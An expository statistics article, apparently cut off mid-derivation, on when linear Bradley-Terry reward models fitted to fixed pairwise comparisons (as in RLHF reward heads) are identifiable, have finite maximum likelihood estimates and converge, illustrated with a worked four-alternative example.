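# Estimating linear reward models from pairwise comparisons of fixed alternatives

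## Reward parameters, features and pairwise comparisons

A linear reward model assigns each option a reward, which is a weighted sum of the option's known features. Researchers estimate the unknown weights by showing people two options at a time, asking which is better, and choosing the weights that make the collected answers most probable. People have long used this method to rate sports teams and consumer products. Its most prominent use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human judgements of a language model's responses and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward.

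If the list of pairs is fixed before anyone judges them, we can work out mathematically whether the estimate approaches the true weights as judgments accumulate, and how many judgments a given accuracy requires. These results depend on a model of how people choose, and on the decision to ask people for choices.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

People often compare two items more accurately than they score them. A score between 0 and 100 would be more informative than a choice if people made no more error in giving it, because the choice can be worked out from two scores. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In seven experiments with 100 workers each, they randomly assigned every worker either to give numbers (such as the area of a circle, a person's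 age or the pitch of a piano note) or to compare pairs of the same items, then converted the numbers into choices. The direct comparisons contained less error in six of the seven tasks, for instance 6% against 17% for circles and 20% against 29% for piano notes. The exception was a task on product tag-lines, which had no true answer, so they counted disagreements between workers instead and found 44% for comparisons and 42% for converted scores. Workers finished the comparisons sooner in all seven tasks. Comparisons also avoid the differences in how generously or strictly people score.

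The gap can be much wider in expert work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Averaged over 30 tasks, rankings from comparisons correlated at 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from scores against an expert checklist correlated at 0.150. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a scoring. However, the better documents were also longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. The experiment cannot determine whether the lawyers mistook length for quality or whether length is part of quality in legal drafting. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that annotators also worked faster,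 and agreed more often, when they compared captions than when they rated them.

A comparison does not record how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from comparisons alone, because improving the response to one prompt often worsens the response to another, and comparisons do not show which change matters more. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison. They propose asking people how much they would pay for the improvement, and collected such amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses. Each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, though the test somewhat favours the first model because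 its training data were in the same unit as the held-out amounts.

This objection concerns what a reward difference means. In the model below, the difference determines how often people choose one option over another, and treating it as a measure of importance requires a further assumption. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one answer per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A linear model avoids this second problem if it is correct, because every pair that differs in a feature helps to estimate that feature's weight.

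People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If all pairs were equally hard and the two sessions independent, a person who picked a given response with probability 0.8 each time would make the same choice in both sessions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but the results justify treating an answer as a random draw whose odds depend on how far apart the two options are.

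### From a network's last layer to a linear model

To fit a reward model for a language model, developers collect prompts, generate two responses to each, and ask people which response is better. They then take a trained language model and remove its final layer, which converts the network's internal state into predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The remaining network converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state at the last token. A new final layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. The list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

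Developers still build reward models this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor on the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and fits the resulting model to human preference pairs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly describes the standard method as reading the score at the final token and minimising a loss over a fixed dataset of pairs.

The reward is linear in the unknowns only if the network beneath the head stays frozen. Each response then has fixed features, and only the head's weights need to be estimated. The features can still be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make this assumption for the sake of the analysis, and acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, could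 also train the features.

Most practice departs from the assumption in some way. *CRISP* (2026) uses a linear head but trains the whole network along with it, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual procedure. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the network but puts a small nonlinear network with about a million weights on top. The theorems therefore apply exactly to a frozen network with a linear head, and only by analogy to most working reward models. The responses themselves also change once the language model trains against the reward.

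### The Bradley-Terry model

An *alternative* is any option that a person can compare with another; for a language model, it is one response together with its prompt. The *feature vector* φ(a) lists the d known numbers that describe alternative a. The *reward parameter* θ* lists the d unknown true weights, and the reward of a is the inner product of the two:

r(a) = ⟨θ*, φ(a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(a) + … + θ_d φ_d(a), with the weights θ₁, …, θ_d taken from θ*.

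Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four alternatives, small enough to work by hand. We can read the first feature as marking a factual error in a response and the second as marking a helpful illustration. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1), so an error lowers the reward by 1 and an illustration raises it by 0.1.

| Alternative | Feature vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
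| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

D is the best of the four. (In the original there is a third feature, equal to zero for every alternative, with a weight of 0.9. It makes the weights sum to zero, as the setting there requires, and alters no reward.)

When a person compares a with b, the *difference vector* is x = φ(a) − φ(b), and the difference in reward is ⟨θ*, x⟩. The Bradley-Terry model turns that difference into a probability:

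P(a preferred to b) = σ(⟨θ*, x⟩), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at t = 0, so people choose evenly between alternatives of equal reward. Solving for the reward difference gives an equivalent statement: the log-odds, log[P / (1 − P)], equal ⟨θ*, x⟩. Each additional unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. For B against C the difference vector is (1, 0) and the reward difference is −1, so

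P(B preferred to C) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269.

People would pick the response with the error a little more than a quarter of the time.

According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. The classical version has no features. Each item has its own positive strength, and the probability that it beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing strength as e raised to the reward gives the logistic formula.

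### The likelihood

Suppose people have made n comparisons. Let xᵢ be the difference vector of comparison i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first alternative and 0 otherwise. Under a candidate weight vector θ, the first answer has probability σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) and the second 1 − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩), which equals σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is the sum

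ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) ].

Since log σ(t) = t − log(1 + eᵗ) and log σ(−t) = −log(1 + eᵗ), this simplifies to

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − log(1 + exp⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) ].

The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the θ that maximises ℓ. The negative of ℓ is the "Bradley-Terry loss" of the RLHF literature, where each pair contributes −log σ evaluated at the preferred response's score minus the other's. A pair with equal scores contributes log 2, about 0.693.

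The function ℓ is the log-likelihood of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical variables. Here the variables are the difference vectors and the coefficients are θ. Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, the intercept, to ⟨θ, x⟩, but this model has none. Swapping the two alternatives changes x into −x and must change the probability P into 1 − P. With a constant c inside the logistic function, that holds only if c = 0. A nonzero c would describe an advantage for whichever alternative comes first. Sports analysts add such a term to capture home-field advantage, and one could do the same for annotators who favour the response on the left. A constant inside the reward itself, like the one in the *CRISP* reward head, cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Because only reward differences enter ℓ, a set of comparisons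 may also leave some weights undetermined.

The slope of the log-likelihood shows what the fit does with an answer:

∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ ( yᵢ − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) ) xᵢ.

Each comparison pushes θ along its own difference vector, by the gap between the answer and its predicted probability. At a finite maximum the pushes cancel. Take ten comparisons of B with C, of which B wins three, and ten of A with B, of which A wins five. The difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two weights separate:

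ℓ(θ) = 3θ₁ − 10 log(1 + e^θ₁) + 5θ₂ − 10 log(1 + e^θ₂).

Setting the slopes to zero gives σ(θ₁) = 0.3 and σ(θ₂) = 0.5, so the estimate is (log(3/7), 0), or about (−0.85, 0), while the true value is (−1, 0.1). The estimate gives D a reward of 0, although nobody compared D with anything. This ties D with C, but D's true reward is 0.1 higher than C's.

### Fixed design

A *fixed design* is a list of compared pairs, with repetitions, chosen before the answers are collected and independently of them. Shah and colleagues represent the compared pairs as edges of a graph that the researcher constructs offline and that does not depend on the observations. Under a fixed design, x₁, …, xₙ are constants, and y₁, …, yₙ are independent random variables with P(yᵢ = 1) = σ(⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩).

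Comparison datasets for language models seldom start from a list of pairs fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues assume that each prompt comes from a fixed distribution and its responses from a distribution that depends on the prompt. The pairs are then random, but the draw does not depend on how anyone judges them. An analyst can therefore condition on the drawn pairs, treating them as if they had been fixed in advance, and apply every result for fixed designs. Zhu and colleagues prove their error bound in this conditional form.

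Conditioning on the list of pairs fails when earlier answers influence later pairs. Suppose a collector begins with B against C, repeats that comparison if B wins, and moves on to A against B if C wins. If the second pair on the list is B against C, then B must have won the first comparison, so the probability of that win is 1 given the list, compared with 0.269 under the model. The analyst can therefore no longer treat the pairs as constants while treating the answers as random.

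Some step-by-step rules avoid this. For active data collection, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing next the pair whose difference vector is least covered by the earlier comparisons. This rule uses only the features of past pairs, so a collector could choose every pair before asking the first question, and the design would be fixed. But if a collector follows a list written in advance and stops as soon as the ranking looks clear, the answers determine n. Filtering pairs by their answers raises the same problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where a participant had called one option much better or much worse than the other, because those answers were more consistent. Weights fitted to a subset chosen this way would not rest on a fixed design.

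### The premises

The convergence theorems and error bounds combine six premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Rewards are linear: a single θ* gives the reward of every alternative as ⟨θ*, φ(a)⟩. In the example this forces A's lead over B to equal D's lead over C, since both pairs have the difference vector (0, 1). If an illustration helped a correct response and made an erroneous one worse, no two weights would fit.
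2. Answers are logistic: the probability of each choice is σ of the reward difference. People who mostly prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first violate this whatever the rewards are.
3. The features are known: the analyst has φ(a) exactly, and it does not change during the fit. Training the network together with its head breaks this premise.
4. Labels are independent: given the pairs, each answer is a separate draw. Several answers from one person with a settled taste may not be.
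5. The pairs are fixed in advance, or the analyst can condition on them. Fang and colleagues caution that in real networks the choice of comparisons and their outcomes may depend on each other.
6. Rewards are bounded: the analyst knows a limit on how far apart two rewards can lie. Shah and colleagues show that without one the worst-case error grows beyond any bound. At a reward difference of 10 the weaker alternative wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a thousand answers will most likely all agree, just as they would at a difference of 20.

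## What a fixed set of comparisons can determine

Suppose all six premises hold, and people answer every question on a fixed list as many times as the analyst likes. For each pair, the share of answers that favour the first alternative then converges to its true probability, and the log-odds give the reward difference ⟨θ*, x⟩ exactly. The analyst may still be unable to work out θ*. For example, if no pair on the list compares a response that contains an error with one that doesn't, the answers carry no information about how much an error lowers the reward.

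A parameter is *identifiable* if no other value would produce the same probabilities. With pairwise comparisons, identifiability depends on which pairs are compared as well as on the model. Fang and colleagues define it relative to the *comparison graph*, whose nodes are the alternatives and whose edges are the compared pairs. For models with features, *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) defines it relative to both the graph and the features.

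### The null space of the comparison covariance

Two candidate weight vectors, θ and θ′, give a pair the same probability exactly when they give it the same reward difference, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. This means ⟨θ − θ′, x⟩ = 0, where x is the pair's difference vector. If θ − θ′ is orthogonal to every difference vector on the list, no amount of data from the list can distinguish θ from θ′.

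One matrix records all of this. The *comparison covariance* is the average of each difference vector times its transpose,

Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and for any vector v

vᵀ Σ_D v = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨v, xᵢ⟩².

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it is zero only if every ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ is zero. The vectors v that satisfy this condition form the null space of Σ_D. The comparisons therefore determine θ* if and only if the null space contains only the zero vector, or equivalently, if the difference vectors span all d dimensions.

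The square root of vᵀ Σ_D v is the *data semi-norm* of v. If v is the error in an estimate, the semi-norm is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. It is a semi-norm because it can be zero for a nonzero error, if that error doesn't change the reward difference of any compared pair.

Even when the null space is nontrivial, the data determine ⟨θ*, u⟩ for every vector u in the span of the difference vectors. Such a u is a weighted sum u = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, so ⟨θ*, u⟩ = Σᵢ cᵢ⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩, and every term on the right is known. If u is outside the span, some v in the null space has ⟨v, u⟩ ≠ 0, and adding v to θ* changes ⟨θ*, u⟩ without changing any answer's probability. An analyst can therefore decide between alternatives a and b whenever φ(a) − φ(b) lies in the span, even if the rest of θ* is unknown.

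Repeating a comparison makes the estimate of that pair's reward difference more precise but doesn't constrain the weights in any new direction. Determining all the weights of a reward head with 4,096 weights, as on LLaMA 7B, therefore requires 4,096 pairs with linearly independent difference vectors.

### What the answers never reveal

A constant added to every reward cancels in every comparison, so the score function is unique only up to a shift, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). In the running example, the features fix this shift by convention, since C has the feature vector (0, 0) and therefore a reward of 0 under any weights.

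Features that depend only on the prompt disappear in the same way when both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a third feature marks medical questions. Both responses to a medical question have it, so the third entry of every difference vector is zero and the comparisons cannot determine its weight. The weight doesn't matter for picking the best response to a given prompt, but without it, a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Learning the weight would require people to compare responses to different prompts, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to that case.

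The comparisons also cannot determine the scale of θ* separately from the noise in people's choices. Let s be the noise level, and write the choice probability as σ(⟨θ*, x⟩ / s). Multiplying θ* and s by the same positive number doesn't change the probability, as Li and Xu (2026) note in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. Shah and colleagues handle this by assuming that s is known, and Zhu and colleagues by setting it to 1.

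The estimated weights are in units of noise. Suppose two groups of annotators both have the weights (−1, 0.1), but one answers carefully, with s = 1, and the other distractedly, with s = 2. The careful group picks B over C with probability 0.269 and the distracted group with probability 0.378. If the analyst sets s to 1 for both, the second group's estimated weights are (−0.5, 0.05), and the analyst cannot tell whether its members mind errors less or pay less attention. The ratio of the two weights and the ranking of the alternatives are still the same for both groups. Some noise is necessary to estimate how much two rewards differ. As s approaches zero, people always choose the better option, so their answers show which reward is larger but not by how much.

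### Connected graphs and spanning differences

The classical Bradley-Terry model, with one free score per alternative, is a special case of the linear model. Each alternative has a feature equal to 1 for that alternative and 0 for all others, so d is the number of alternatives. Comparing alternatives j and k gives information only about the difference between their scores. A vector v is therefore in the null space if its entries for j and k are equal whenever j and k are compared, which makes v constant along any chain of comparisons.

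If the graph is connected, so that a chain of comparisons links every two alternatives, only the overall shift remains unknown. If the graph falls into two pieces, all the scores in one piece can move relative to the other without affecting any answer. That is why Shah and colleagues assume a connected graph throughout. (How tightly it is connected affects accuracy, but not identifiability.)

When alternatives share features, comparing two of them also provides information about others. Three designs for the running example show how much the two conditions can differ. The features of A, B, C and D are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are (−1, 0.1).

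| Compared pairs | Difference vectors | Known with the two features | Known with free scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | (0, 1), (0, −1) | second weight only | A against B; C against D |
| A–B and B–C | (0, 1), (1, 0) | both weights | all differences among A, B and C |
| A–C and B–D | (1, 1), (1, −1) | both weights | A against C; B against D |

Comparisons of A with B and of C with D both test the value of an illustration, so they give no information about the effect of an error. With equal numbers of each comparison, Σ_D has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the lower right corner, and its null space consists of all vectors (t, 0). The data therefore fit the weights (−1, 0.1) and (5, 0.1) equally well. Although people have looked at all four alternatives, the analyst cannot tell whether A or D is best.

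Replacing the C–D comparison with B–C fixes this. The log-odds of B against C are −1, which is the first weight, and the log-odds of A against B are 0.1, which is the second. D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, so these weights also give D's reward, 0.1, even though nobody compared D with anything. With free scores, D would be an isolated node with an arbitrary score. The estimate (−0.85, 0) in the previous section came from this design, so its tie between C and D was sampling error that more answers would remove.

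The pairs A–C and B–D share no alternative, so the comparison graph is disconnected, but the two comparisons still determine both parameters. Their log-odds are θ₁ + θ₂ = −0.9 and θ₁ − θ₂ = −1.1. Adding and subtracting these equations gives θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.1.

Li and Xu use the same four feature vectors and the same two pairs to illustrate a general theorem. The theorem concerns a matrix with one row for each alternative. Its columns are the features, plus one column for each connected piece of the graph, with a 1 for each alternative in the piece and a 0 for the others. With d unrestricted weights and K pieces, the comparisons determine θ* if and only if this matrix has rank d + K. For A–C and B–D the rank is 4, so the comparisons determine θ*. For A–B and C–D the rank is only 3, because the column for the error feature is identical to the column for the piece containing A and B. The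 comparisons therefore fail to determine θ* if some combination of features is constant within every piece of the graph, as a feature that depends only on the prompt is.

A–B and C–D give only one independent direction because the four alternatives sit at the corners of a square, whose opposite sides are parallel. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) shows that for items with "generic pairwise relations", the difference vectors of up to d comparisons have the same rank as the graph's incidence matrix, the table recording which two items each comparison joins. For such items, two separate pairs always give two independent directions. Long lists of continuous features seldom produce exact parallels, but handmade yes-or-no features often do.

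The difference between these two conditions is crucial for language models. If a dataset has two responses to each prompt, its graph consists of isolated edges, one for each prompt. With free scores, the comparisons would determine only which of the two responses to each prompt people preferred, and by how much. Any transfer from one prompt to another depends on the shared weights.

A connected graph determines every reward difference among its alternatives, because the difference vectors along any chain add up, but it does not guarantee that the weights are identifiable. Suppose length were a third feature and responses were long exactly when they were illustrated. Even comparisons of all possible pairs would then determine only the sum of the weights on length and illustration. Length and quality were similarly confounded in the lawyers' comparisons in *JudgmentBench*.

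### Constraints as normalisations and as assumptions

When the comparisons don't fully determine the scores, analysts usually add an equation. For free scores on a connected graph, Fang and colleagues state that it is enough to set any weighted sum of the scores to zero, provided the coefficients do not themselves add up to zero. Adding c to every score changes the weighted sum by c times the total of the coefficients, so exactly one value of c makes the sum zero. The usual choice is to make the scores sum to zero, a normalisation that changes no reward difference.

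Zhu and colleagues apply this equation to linear rewards, requiring the d weights to sum to zero "to ensure the identifiability" of θ*. The equation has a different effect with general features, because adding c to every weight can then change the differences between rewards. Each alternative's reward changes by c times the sum of its features, which is 1 for every alternative in the free-score model but ranges from 0 for C to 2 for A in the running example.

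In the design with comparisons A–B and C–D, the data give θ₂ = 0.1, and the sum-to-zero constraint then forces θ₁ = −0.1. The estimated penalty for an error is a tenth of the true penalty, and the comparisons provide no information about it. Under this estimate, B would beat C with probability 0.475, while the true probability is 0.269. In Zhu and colleagues' own version, which has a third feature that is always zero, the true weights do sum to zero, but the constraint gives only θ₁ + θ₃ = −0.1, so the penalty remains unknown. The null space in that version has two dimensions, and a single equation can remove at most one.

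The constraint is harmless if it fixes θ along a direction in which no two alternatives differ, as when it sets the weight of that third feature. Otherwise it is an assumption about preferences and needs its own justification. Zhu and colleagues' error bound still holds because it does not require θ* to be identifiable. It allows for several equally good estimates and measures error using Σ_D with a small term added.

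A fit without the constraint still sets the part of θ that the comparisons don't test. Each comparison moves the estimate along its own difference vector, so a fit by gradient steps that starts from zero stays in the span of those vectors. For A–B and C–D, it approaches (0, 0.1), which gives errors no weight and ties A with D. A penalty on the squared length of θ also sets the untested part to zero, while a fit that starts from random weights and has no penalty leaves that part at its starting value. Li and Xu define an identifiable version of the model by setting the untested part to zero. This doesn't change the probability of any answer on the list, but it gives no reason to believe the result for a pair outside the span.

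Analysts who doubt that reward is linear in the features sometimes give each alternative a free score as well. These scores can reproduce the effect of any fixed feature, so the weights are not identifiable without further constraints. In Li and Xu's example, the scores must sum to zero and be orthogonal to the features, which attributes to the features everything they can explain. A connected comparison graph is then enough for identification. Features that change between comparisons, such as which response appeared on the left, are easier to separate from the scores. For these, *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* finds that requiring only that the scores sum to zero is often enough.

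### What the Bradley-Terry formula contributes

Even with free scores, the logistic formula can determine the probability for one pair from the probabilities for other pairs. Suppose a beats c with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.8, and nobody has compared a with b. The odds are 1.5 and 4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the odds of b beating a are 4 / 1.5, which is a probability of about 0.727.

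A much weaker assumption, *strong stochastic transitivity*, is that the items have a ranking in which a higher-ranked item beats any third item at least as often as a lower-ranked one does. Here it implies only that b ranks above a and beats it with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. More answers about c will not narrow that range.

Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that such gaps can add up to an error that never goes away. Let m be the number of items, and let k be the size of the largest set in which nobody compared any two members. For any method of estimating all the pairwise probabilities, there are transitive preferences on which its expected squared error, averaged over the m × m table of probabilities, is at least

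k(k − 1) / (4m²).

The proof uses two worlds that produce the same data. In both, the higher-ranked item always wins. The k items that nobody compared with each other take the top k places, in reverse order in the second world, and everything else is the same. Each comparison on the list involves at least one item outside this set, so its result is the same in both worlds. But the two tables differ completely on k(k − 1) entries, so any estimate must be badly wrong about those entries in one world or the other.

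In a star, people compare one central item with each of the others. A star is connected, so under the Bradley-Terry model unlimited answers determine every score. For 100 items, k is 99 and the bound is about 0.243. Ignoring the data and answering ½ for every pair gives an error of about 0.248 in these worlds, so without the formula, the star's comparisons reduce the error by almost nothing in the worst case. The bound for a long path is smaller, approaching 1/16, but neither bound shrinks as answers accumulate.

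The worst case requires an unlucky match between the ranking and the graph, so a researcher may be able to avoid it by assigning items to nodes at random. Pananjady and colleagues show that with two random assignments, the expected error is at most proportional to the average of 1/√d over the nodes, where d is the number of comparisons at a node. The expected error therefore goes to zero as m grows on many graphs, even on one made of two disconnected halves in which every pair within a half is compared. Random assignment makes each half a random sample of the items, so an item's share of wins within its half approximates its share overall. Stars and paths remain poor designs because most of their nodes have only one or two comparisons.

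The advantage of the formula nearly disappears when people compare every pair. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that, with one answer per pair, the best achievable error is at most of order (log m)² / m under transitivity alone, compared with 1/m under models such as Bradley-Terry. The errors are also nearly equal when people compare a random selection of pairs that is not too sparse.

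## When the maximum likelihood estimate exists and converges

Even when a list of pairs can determine every weight, the likelihood may have no maximum for the answers people give. In the design with the pairs A–B and B–C, suppose people compare B with C five times and choose C each time. These answers contribute 5 log σ(−θ₁) to the log-likelihood, which is −3.47 at θ₁ = 0, −0.24 at θ₁ = −3 and −0.0002 at θ₁ = −10. This term keeps rising as θ₁ falls, because σ(−θ₁) approaches 1 without reaching it, so no finite θ₁ maximizes the likelihood and the estimated penalty for an error is infinite.

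Five answers all agree with probability about 0.21. Under the true weights, C beats B with probability 0.731, so m answers all agree with probability 0.731^m + 0.269^m, which falls to about 0.044 for m = 10 and 0.002 for m = 20.

### Separation

Let zᵢ be the feature vector of the alternative that the person preferred in comparison i, minus that of the other alternative. A weight vector v agrees with the answer if ⟨v, zᵢ⟩ is positive and contradicts it if ⟨v, zᵢ⟩ is negative. A dataset shows *complete separation* if some v agrees with every answer. It shows *quasi-complete separation* if no v does that, but some v agrees with at least one answer and contradicts none. In all other cases the answers *overlap*. The maximum likelihood estimate exists if and only if the answers overlap. This is the general condition for logistic regression from *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates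 in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984), as restated in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018).

The reason is visible once the log-likelihood is written in terms of zᵢ:

ℓ(θ) = −Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)).

If v separates the answers, moving from any θ to θ + tv with t > 0 raises at least one term of this sum and lowers none, so no θ is a maximum. If the answers overlap, every direction contradicts at least one answer, and the log-probability of that answer falls at least in proportion to the distance moved. The log-likelihood ℓ therefore falls to minus infinity in every direction, so it has a maximum at a finite θ. This maximum is unique when the difference vectors span all d dimensions, because ℓ is then strictly concave.

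Under quasi-complete separation, part of the estimate stays finite. Suppose C beats B five times out of five and A beats B three times out of five. The vector (−1, 0) ranks C above B and ties A with B, so θ₁ diverges to minus infinity while θ₂ converges to log(3/2) (about 0.41). The analyst can still estimate D's lead over C, but not the size of any difference that involves an error. With five comparisons of each pair, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the two weights is infinite.

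An analyst can test for separation before fitting. Candès and Sur use a linear program that maximises the sum of the ⟨v, zᵢ⟩, with every ⟨v, zᵢ⟩ at least zero and every entry of v between −1 and 1. The data are separated if the maximum is positive. Without such a test, separation is easy to miss, because a fitting routine stops after some number of steps and prints finite weights. According to SAS's documentation for its logistic regression routine, *The LOGSELECT Procedure*, the log-likelihood tends to zero under complete separation and to another constant under quasi-complete separation, while the estimated covariance matrix grows without bound. The routine checks for these symptoms, but it detects quasi-complete separation less reliably, so SAS advises users to treat large standard errors as a warning.

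### Chains of wins

For the classical model, with one free score per alternative, the condition can be stated using a graph that has an arrow from each alternative to every alternative it has beaten. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with proving that a unique finite MLE exists exactly when, however one divides the alternatives into two groups, some member of the first has beaten some member of the second. Equivalently, a path of arrows leads from every alternative to every other. Connectedness was enough for identifiability, but it is not enough here because it ignores the direction of the arrows. If an alternative has won all its comparisons, no arrow leads to it, so the condition fails and the alternative's score goes to infinity.

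Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, derive this condition from Albert and Anderson's theorem and show what can still be estimated when it fails. If chains of wins run both ways between alternatives i and j, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only from i to j, that probability is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, it is arbitrary. After removing the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1, the analyst can estimate the remaining strengths in the usual way.

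Shared features make separation less likely. If v separates the answers in a linear model, the scores ⟨v, φ(a)⟩ separate them in the classical model. So whenever Ford's condition holds, a linear model with spanning difference vectors also has a finite MLE. The linear model can have a finite MLE even when Ford's condition fails. For example, if people compare A–B, B–C, C–D and A–D, and D wins every time it appears while answers on the other two pairs are split, D's score in the classical model is infinite. In the linear model, the split between A and B shows that an illustration doesn't always win, and the split between B and C shows that an error doesn't always lose, so both weights and D's reward are finite.

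If each prompt has only two responses and one answer, every arrow points one way, and free scores always separate completely.

### Bounds and penalties

One remedy is to maximise the likelihood only over weights within a chosen bound. The permitted set is then closed and bounded, so a maximum always exists. But when the answers separate, the estimate lies at the edge of the set, and its size depends on the bound the analyst chose. With five comparisons of B and C, the average estimate of θ₁ over all possible answers is −0.64 if the bound on its absolute value is 1, −0.99 if it is 2 and −1.62 if it is 5. The true value is −1, so the average for a bound of 2 is close only by chance. As answers accumulate, the bound stops affecting the estimate, provided it contains the true weights. Otherwise, an error remains however much data is collected. Bong and Rinaldo object that analysts often have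 no basis for choosing a bound.

A *ridge penalty* subtracts (ρ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, which discourages very large weights and guarantees a unique estimate. Fang and colleagues note that the penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior on the scores. If C wins all five comparisons with B, the penalised estimate of θ₁ is −2.82 for ρ = 0.1 and −1.18 for ρ = 1. Unlike a loose bound, the penalty also pulls the estimate towards zero when the MLE exists. It shrinks the weights most in directions with little data, so it can change the ratio between weights as well as their scale.

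A fixed ρ becomes negligible beside a growing log-likelihood. But the bias persists if the analyst adds a constant penalty to the average loss per comparison. With a penalty of 0.05θ₁², unlimited comparisons of B and C give an estimate of −0.68 for θ₁ instead of −1. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, bound the error for free scores on any connected graph. Their bound contains a sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of comparisons per pair, and a bias proportional to the penalty and to the range of the rewards. They average the answers for each pair and suggest a penalty that shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, which keeps the bias from dominating.

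### Consistency with a fixed number of features

An estimator is *consistent* if the probability of an error larger than any given size goes to zero as data accumulate. Suppose the number of features and the true weights are fixed, the labels are independent, and the difference vectors have bounded length. Then the MLE is consistent if and only if the smallest eigenvalue of nΣ_D grows without limit. This eigenvalue is the minimum of Σᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩² over unit vectors v, so information must accumulate in every direction.

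A large n does not guarantee this. Suppose a collector asks about B and C five times and then only about A and B. The smallest eigenvalue stays at 5. Even after a million answers, the estimate of θ₁ has only six possible values, one for each number of times B could have beaten C. It is still infinite with probability 0.21.

Comparing more pairs in the right direction may not be enough either, if the pairs become too similar. If every comparison tests response length, and the length difference in comparison i is 1/i, the squared differences never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.64, which is too little for the estimate to converge to the true value. If the differences shrink only as 1/√i, the sum of their squares grows like log n, and the estimate converges, although very slowly. The estimate can therefore be consistent even if the smallest eigenvalue of the average, Σ_D, falls to zero, as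 long as it falls more slowly than 1/n.

The condition is necessary. If the smallest eigenvalue stays bounded, then some direction v has a bounded sum Σᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩², and the answers people would give under θ* and θ* + v remain statistically similar even in an infinite dataset. No method can then tell these two weight vectors apart with certainty.

Sufficiency follows from the shape of the log-likelihood. The relevant matrix is the *Fisher information*,

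F(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩).

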